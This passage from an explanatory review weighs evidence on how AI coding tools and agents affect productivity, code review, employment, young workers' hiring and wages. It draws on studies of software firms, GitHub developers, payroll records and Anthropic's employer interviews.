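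Users' knowledge of the subject made more difference to their success than their occupation did. Users whom Claude rated as novices at the task reached verified success in 15% of sessions, while those rated intermediate or higher reached it in 28–33%. An accountant who had never used Python could still count as an expert if she told Claude exactly which rules a bookkeeping program must follow and noticed when the program mishandled the end of the month. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without any code in 19% of cases, and other users in 5–7%.

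These ratings may exaggerate the value of expertise. Claude judged each user's expertise from the same transcripts, partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a competent person could look like a novice if the session went badly. Anthropic, which sells the tool it was studying, could not see whether anyone used the programs afterwards.

Even if the success rates are accurate, they describe lawyers using a coding agent and don't show how well AI does a lawyer's job. If a lawyer has Claude Code write a script that flags missing clauses in a folder of contracts, the session counts as legal, and as a success if the script works. Claude may have had no part in deciding whether a missing clause matters or whether to reopen negotiations over it. Across all sessions, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80% of the decisions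 about how to do it.

People can also use AI for tasks that belong to other occupations. In the survey of Claude users that Anthropic published in June 2026, managers were 23% of respondents, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of Claude sessions, so many managers were evidently using Claude for other work.

The Argument's *AI can do work. Can it do a job?* gives an example of work that the usage records leave out. A lawyer is about to settle a trust dispute between siblings when the client decides to go to court instead. The lawyer has to change the strategy while also keeping the client's confidence and keeping the case profitable. A script that finds clauses in contracts does none of this. It could still reduce the number of lawyers a firm needs if junior associates used to spend their days reading those contracts, but a count of successful sessions cannot show whether that has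 happened.

### From faster coding to finished software

Software is the best place to test the last of the four steps, the claim that ability changes jobs, because there is little doubt about AI's ability there. Economists ask what share of a productivity gain on one task passes through to finished output or employment.

Suppose coding takes 30 of every 100 hours a software engineer works, and AI makes it three times as fast. Coding now takes 10 hours and the other work still takes 70, so the engineer finishes in 80 hours what used to take 100. Output per hour rises by 25% (100 / 80 = 1.25). If AI made coding instantaneous, output per hour would rise by 43%.

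The gain shrinks if faster coding makes other work slower. Suppose 20 of the remaining 70 hours go to reviewing colleagues' code, and code written with AI takes 50% longer to review. Review then takes 30 hours, the total is 90 hours, and output rises by only 11%.

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found a review problem of this kind in records from 718 firms. They compared how each firm's work changed after it adopted AI with changes over the same months at firms that had not yet adopted it. Firms adopted at different times partly because security checks, legal approval and trials took longer at some than at others. The comparison isolates AI's effect if early and late adopters would otherwise have developed alike. That assumption could be wrong if faster-growing firms also approve new tools faster.

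After firms adopted coding agents, their engineers added 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more pull requests, which are code changes sent for review. Reviews took longer, contained more comments and led to more revisions. Chen and Stratton found no statistically significant increase in completed tasks or projects, and the tasks did not seem to get larger. Their estimates rule out a rise in output of more than 12%.

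If coding is 30% of the job and becomes 30% faster, the formula predicts that output will rise by about 7%. The study could not rule out a gain this modest. Chen and Stratton also measured adoption by firm, so their averages include engineers who never used the tools.

Pass-through looks similarly weak in public software projects. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used AI. The table gives the cumulative effect of adopting automatic code completion, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work alone:

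| Measure | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (packaged versions for users) | 1.3 |

The 180% rise in commits led to only a 30% rise in releases. Part of the gap may be due to how releases are counted, because a release that contains more improvements than before still counts as one.

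Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which people have to work on what AI produces at each stage. The model depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily more of one input can make up for less of another. They estimate it at 0.25, which is low. If AI's output *a* and human effort *h* both start at 1 and matter equally, a single stage then produces

(½*a*⁻³ + ½*h*⁻³)^(−1/3).

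If AI's output doubles while human effort stays the same, the stage produces 21% more. Tripling AI's output gives 24%, and even an unlimited supply gives only 26%. The equal weights are invented, but with any weights, a low elasticity means that human effort soon limits what the stage can produce. That limit would rise if AI took over some of the human effort.

In the four app marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, the number of new apps rose overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. A larger share of them failed to attract even a modest audience. The additional apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet. The data exclude software that companies write for their own use, which doesn't have to compete for the public's attention. Demirer and colleagues caution that their estimates may not apply to other fields.

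### A company that doubled its code changes

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to double the number of pull requests they completed within a year, using AI. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 of its developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached the target in the tenth month, and its review process changed greatly along the way:

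| Measure | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share in which a human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI system reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests doubled, but AI probably caused only part of the increase. When He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of coworkers in the same months, they attributed a 1.5-fold increase to AI. The rest came in early 2026 among all developers at once, and may have been due to AI reviewers, better models or something unrelated.

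Developers' output rose about 12% when they first started using AI, and rose further as they used it more. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output, though people who were already becoming more productive may have chosen to use AI more. The gain was 44% in projects begun since 2022, but only 12% in older ones, too little to distinguish from no effect. A bank or hospital with decades-old systems might therefore gain much less than this company did.

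These results are compatible with Chen and Stratton's. Pull requests are an intermediate product, and Demirer's team also found that they rose far more than releases did. The team did not measure what the added code achieved for customers.

Each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle, so the company gave much of the checking to AI. The share of changes that engineers later reversed did not rise, though quality may still have fallen, because reversals miss faults that nobody has noticed yet. The company's output still kept growing with less human checking of each change. This suggests that the review problem other firms ran into may be temporary, at least in software.

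Reviewing AI's output is a problem outside software too. Wilmers and colleagues calculated that Anthropic's non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. A lawyer could have one AI system check a contract drafted by another, but would still be responsible for any mistake both missed.

### Are other professions better protected?

In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, a June 2026 essay in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that mass layoffs caused by AI should have appeared first in software, which has very capable AI tools and few legal barriers to using them. Such layoffs have not appeared there, so the two conclude that most other professions are probably "even more cushioned".

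They divide knowledge work into three layers: deciding what to do, executing it, and delivering a result that someone has checked and will answer for. In their view, AI has already compressed most of the execution in software, but better models alone will not compress the other two layers. When AI can make a decision, every competitor can use it to do so, and people move on to harder decisions. Customers and courts will also want someone to hold accountable. Law and medicine have the same layers as software, with stricter rules about who may deliver the result.

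Narayanan and Kapoor cite studies in which coding takes up from 9% to 61% of developers' time. If AI tripled the speed of coding, output would rise by 6% at the low end and 69% at the high end. Their argument is therefore much stronger for an engineer who spends most of the week in meetings and testing than for one who mainly writes code.

They also argue that companies blame AI for layoffs that have other causes. The payments company Block cited AI when it cut 4,000 jobs in February, but it had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was in financial difficulty. Since March 2025, New York has asked companies to state on layoff notices whether automation was a cause. By late May 2026 only one, Nespresso, had said it was, for 46 of the roughly 25,000 workers laid off in the state. Companies may under-report, since they gain nothing by declaring automation, but the under-reporting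 would have to be very large for AI to be the main cause.

Narayanan and Kapoor cite another survey, of more than 1,000 executives, in which 21% had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI and 2% had made them because of AI already in use. They treat this as evidence that executives believe the hype. But the workers cut in anticipation of AI still lost their jobs, so extrapolation from coding can lead to job losses even where it is wrong about what AI can do.

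Layoffs are also a poor measure of the total effect, as Narayanan and Kapoor accept, because firms can shrink by hiring fewer people. They cite a study by Federal Reserve economists, which estimated that employment in coding jobs has grown about three percentage points a year more slowly since ChatGPT's release than it would have without AI. Over five years, that difference would add up to about one-seventh fewer coding jobs. The study left out self-employment, which may account for some of the difference.

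The programmer Simon Willison (2026), who otherwise welcomed the essay, wrote that AI already helps him both decide what to build and check the result. He thinks his deep understanding of the problem is what remains valuable. If he is right, the outer layers can shrink too. Accountability rules may require a person to sign off on the work, but they don't prevent one person from signing off on what ten people used to produce.

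Differences in demand may be a larger problem for the comparison with other professions. Narayanan and Kapoor expect employment in software to hold up partly because people buy much more software when it gets cheaper. They contrast this with farming, where machines destroyed most of the jobs because people can eat only so much. Demand for some professional work is also limited. A company needs one audit a year however little it costs, and a family doesn't buy more probate work when the price halves. Accountants may therefore lose more jobs than programmers, even if they have more legal protection.

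The essay is convincing that very capable AI can spread through a profession without sudden mass layoffs. Its forecast that further improvement won't change this is less convincing, because no one has yet had AI that could reliably make decisions and check results, so its effects have not been observed.

### Young workers, pay and total employment

The strongest sign that AI may be reducing employment comes from data on people at the start of their careers. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University analysed records from ADP, America's largest payroll company. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as programming, fell by 16% relative to the least exposed. Employment among older workers in the same occupations did not show a similar fall.

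Brynjolfsson's team compared workers within the same firms, so a bad year at firms with many programmers can't be the whole explanation. The result also held when they left out technology companies. But they could not observe what would have happened without AI. Employers who hired too many junior staff in 2021, or who cut training when interest rates rose, might have hired fewer young people in these occupations anyway. Most of the fall came before the much better coding agents of late 2025, so if AI caused it, it did so with weaker tools.

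Other studies find little effect on workers as a whole. Economists at Anthropic found no systematic rise in unemployment among highly exposed workers since late 2022, although they saw suggestive evidence that firms were hiring fewer young people in exposed occupations. Unemployment figures can easily miss such a change, because a computer science graduate who can't find a programming job and works in a café counts as employed. The Argument also mentions research in which industries with high exposure to AI added jobs about one percentage point faster than others, but an industry can add jobs while hiring fewer beginners.

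AI may affect pay before it affects the number of jobs. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a study for the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using Claude's usage data to measure exposure to AI. They found no detectable effect on employment, but real wage growth in highly exposed occupations fell by 6.7% after 2023. They think firms are keeping the gains from AI by holding down wages. That explanation is doubtful because the lowest-paid quarter of workers accounted for much of the effect and top earners showed none. If it were right, wages should also have weakened in programming, which pays well and is what people use Claude for most.

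Chen and Stratton's study of software firms is better evidence of whether AI causes changes in employment than any comparison of occupations, because they knew when each firm adopted AI. They found no significant change in employment. Their estimates rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in a firm's total staff after it adopted agents, but a fall of up to 13.8% in the number of engineers remains possible. Their data end in March 2026, so the study could not have captured effects that take several years to build up.

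### What employers report

Interviews with managers can show why a company didn't hire someone, which payroll records don't capture. *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (Neely, 2026) reports on Anthropic's interviews at 58 American companies that use Claude. Two-thirds of the companies said they were hiring less because of AI, but only two described anyone losing a job because the company had eliminated the position. Most of the reductions were at companies that expected to grow without the extra staff they would once have needed. About a third came from leaving posts empty when people resigned.

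One company cut the number of reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90% after an AI agent began checking documents against the company's approval rules. Another decided it could do without junior analysts because its executives could now use AI to query its databases themselves. Neely objects that juniors learn what to question in the results by writing and defending such queries. Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录* (2026), a Chinese account of the study, describes a law firm that addresses this problem by having junior lawyers review AI drafts together with senior ones, so that the juniors still develop judgement.

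An employer's explanation is direct evidence about cause, but it can be wrong. A manager who says that AI replaced ten planned hires is guessing what the company would have done without it. Employers may also choose an explanation that makes them look good. In a survey that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, 59% of American hiring managers admitted emphasising AI when they explained hiring freezes or layoffs, because it sounded better than financial trouble. The interviews were anonymous, which reduced this temptation, but the interviewers worked for the companies' AI supplier.

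Faisal (2026), in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet*, notes that the researchers chose the companies for variety, from trucking firms to hedge funds. The interviews so chosen show that some employers outside software credit AI with staff savings, but not how many do. Huxiu reports that 55% of the uses with a clear benefit raised output, while 19% cut costs. A company that uses AI mainly to produce more may hire fewer people than it planned and still employ more than the year before.

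Contractors may be losing work sooner than employees. Nine of the companies had cut back on outsourcing, including software development, customer service and legal work, and Faisal reports that offshore contractors were among the first affected. When an American company stops using a contractor in Manila or Bangalore, the lost work doesn't appear in American payroll or unemployment records.
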